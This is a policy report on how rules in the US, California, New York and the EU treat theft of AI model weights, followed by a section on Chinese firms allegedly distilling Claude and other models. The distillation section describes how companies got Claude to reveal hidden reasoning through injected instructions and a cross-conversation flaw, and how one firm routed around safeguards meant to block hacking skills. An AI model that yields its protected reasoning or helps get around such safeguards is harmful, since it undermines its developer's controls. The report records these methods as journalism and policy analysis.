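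Controlled access would have prevented this kind of leak, because approved researchers would have had no file to pass on. It would also have ruled out much of the work Meta wanted to encourage, since researchers need the weights to study a model's internal calculations or retrain it on their own computers.

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted part of that argument, writing that open models let more people find and fix flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. They offered little evidence that LLaMA had caused harm, citing its use to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder and Stanford's removal of its Alpaca demonstration after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. On crime, they could say only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model.

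Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, called the Senate letter a "nasty gram" meant to intimidate open-source developers. The letter did not deter Meta, which published the weights of Llama 2 six weeks later.

### Voluntary promises and an abandoned export rule

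On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to look for insider threats. The commitments covered only future models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4.

The White House text did not mention LLaMA, so the timing is the only link to the leak. Because the text referred to "unreleased" weights, Meta could sign it three days after publishing Llama 2. The companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments.

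President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

A week before that, the Commerce Department had announced the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted many transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, and officials would normally have refused applications for other recipients. It did not cover published weights, or closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

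Requiring an export licence does little to prevent theft, because thieves would not apply for one. The rule was better suited to stopping a company from selling its weights to an untrusted buyer or storing them in a poorly protected foreign data centre.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries it placed in a lower tier.

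### California, New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same basic structure but takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's law differs in scope because it exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

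A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights. Neither state sets a minimum standard, such as one of RAND's security levels. A company with modest security can therefore comply by describing it accurately, but one that promises strong security and doesn't provide it risks a penalty.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must provide adequate cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other means.

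The EU code is much more specific about weights than either American law. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Its listed measures include encryption, background checks on people with access, and a register of every device that holds unreleased weights. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

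| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with a link to New York | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Security of weights | Follow a published plan | Follow a published plan | Adequate protection; the code lists measures |
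| Must the developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | No | No | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Deadline for a reportable theft | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

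The American penalties apply only to large developers and are small for companies of that size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's percentage-based fine exceeds its fixed one once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, which might well exceed the cost of improving its security.

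None of these rules would have covered the two best-documented leaks. By the usual rule of thumb, training LLaMA 65B took about 0.55 septillion calculations, or a twentieth of the EU threshold of 10 septillion. Llama 2 70B, from which Mistral made miqu, took about 0.8 septillion, and Mistral's retraining is unlikely to have brought the total up to the threshold. The rules also bind developers, so they do not cover companies that only store other people's weights, as Fireworks AI did.

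#### How New York narrowed its reporting rule

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the June 2025 version could treat unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable safety incident if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had happened.

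Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the text on the New York State Senate website, theft of weights is now a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", the same condition California uses.

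The reporting deadline also changed. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly therefore has longer to report.

The narrower rule excludes even the copying of a complete model. There are reasonable arguments for limiting reports. "Unauthorised access" could include an employee who opens the wrong folder, and regulators might receive so many minor reports that they overlook a serious one. A report on a recent break-in also describes the victim's weaknesses, so each extra copy of the report creates some risk. But the legislature could have addressed these concerns by requiring reports only when someone copies a complete model.

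#### Federal challenges

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, and directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. As of March 2026, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the order could not override those laws without further action by a federal agency or a court, and companies should assume that both states' requirements still apply.

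A federal rule could also replace part of New York's without a court fight. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the state's new AI office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

### A theft that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose a large Californian developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the complete weights of its best closed model. Customers in New York and Europe use the model through a paid service, and the developer has signed the EU code. Nobody has seen the stolen copy in use.

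California requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists this among the main kinds of critical safety incident. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A collapse in the developer's share price would not qualify, because the law does not count lost equity value as property damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

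The shorter deadline for emergencies probably doesn't apply to a theft that has hurt nobody either. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But such a theft isn't a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the developer could know that the thief was dangerous and still have no duty to report it.

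The answer is the same in New York. New York's original rule would probably have required the developer to report by Thursday 4 March, since a model this capable could plausibly cause critical harm in a criminal's hands.

The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and names the exfiltration of weights as an example, so the AI Office should receive a report by Saturday 6 March. The developer's lawyers might object that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its harm, such as a death or damage to property. That objection would be weak if the company had signed the code, which sets a separate deadline for stolen weights, but it might work if the company had not signed.

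Two more general rules could apply as well:

- If the model has memorised Europeans' personal data from its training text, the theft may be a data breach, which the developer must report to a privacy regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
- If the developer's shares trade on an American exchange, a 2023 rule gives it four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a company's main product would be hard to call immaterial.

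Under SB 53, California can also penalise a developer for failing to inform the government of a theft if its published plan says that it will report any theft. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. The company could say nothing publicly about the theft, but it would be taking a legal risk if it claimed that its weights were secure.

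If a criminal uses the stolen copy in September and someone is injured, California's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen. The developer cannot monitor a copy on somebody else's computer, and police investigating the injury may not know which model the criminal used. Reporting the theft in March would have given the authorities six months to look for the file.

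California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report on these incidents by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report could be empty even if weights were stolen in 2026, because developers do not have to report thefts that hurt no one.

### Do these rules burden open-weight developers?

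Thierer's complaint about the senators' letter applies to regulation more generally. He argued that officials are nervous about open-source software because it is harder to control, and that companies selling closed products would like a competitor to disappear. A rule that treated every uncontrolled copy of a model as a security failure would make open-weight releases impossible.

None of the rules described here does that. The two state laws require a plan for securing unreleased weights, and the EU code's security measures stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights. The code also exempts any model less capable than one already available to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to secure the weights only until release, which it would normally want to do anyway.

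The size thresholds also exempt most small developers. A university laboratory that retrains a published model uses far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations of its own, but California also counts the computing used to train the original model. As open-weight models grow, the law could therefore cover more of the people who retrain them.

The objection is stronger for gated releases. Meta, for example, gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers. If a developer did the same with 500 researchers, a regulator could reasonably treat the weights as still unreleased, and the developer would have to worry about security on 500 sets of university computers. It might find it simpler to release the weights to everyone or to no one. If it chose no one, researchers who would have qualified for gated access would lose out.

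Other duties continue after publication, including the duty to report deaths and injuries. An open-weight developer will find these duties harder to meet than a closed-model developer will, because it can't see how people use its model. This difficulty comes from the reporting rules, not the security rules.

### The turn to distillation

By 2026 American officials were much more concerned about Chinese companies training models on the answers of American ones. On 23 February Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns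 to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, as Reuters reported in an article carried by Dunya News.

These campaigns fall outside the rules on weights, because the distillers never held the file.

#### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

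The advisory lists which models each company allegedly used and for what purpose. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such details make the accusation more credible, but the agencies did not publish the records behind them.

Some of the dates are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used either model to make the original version. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but even then the campaign would have continued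 past mid-2025.

The agencies added that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated anything.

The agencies asked American companies to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to share what they find with one another. They also recommended subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. A company that does this will sometimes mistake an honest customer who sends many requests for a distiller, and give that customer worse answers without explanation.

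#### Anthropic's account

Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Five of them are also in the advisory. Anthropic added Xiaomi and SenseTime but did not mention StepFun.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
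| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – |

The exchanges total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. The periods differ greatly in length, so DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's even though its total was only about half as large.

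The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally returns only as a summary. Each of Alibaba's requests included an instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a flaw that let them recover hidden reasoning from one conversation by starting another.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' questions to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers to customers as those of its Kimi model. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, had apparently chosen a Chinese model, but the surveillance-camera data they uploaded about a single person went to Anthropic, an American company.

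Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", but outsiders can't check the account records it relied on. Anthropic also competes with these companies and benefits if customers distrust them. The advisory's agreement with Anthropic supports the attribution only mildly, because the agencies may have got much of their information from Anthropic.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies learned. Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, so some of the 190 million exchanges involved no new training data.

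Better independent evidence came in November, when Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that Chinese organisations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train rivals. The documents are from Chinese sources, so they don't depend on Anthropic's claims. They support the claim that distillation is widespread, but not necessarily Anthropic's figures for each company.

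#### The Chinese reply

The six companies named in the advisory did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's Commerce Ministry said in a statement on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

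The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. This is a fair point about the technique, but many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow distillation. The accusation also does not answer the American agencies' main complaint, which was about fraudulent accounts, proxy services that made requests hard to trace, and broken terms of use. The ministry's only response on the terms was that they were unfair, particularly the restrictions on where customers may live.

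#### Action so far

Anthropic's countermeasures include identity checks for suspicious accounts and a system that stops new API customers from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Fable's safeguards did not stop Z.ai from finding another source, which supports the agencies' advice that companies share information.

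The US government had taken less direct action. As of mid-October, distillation had not led it to put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Restrictions on processors may matter more. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
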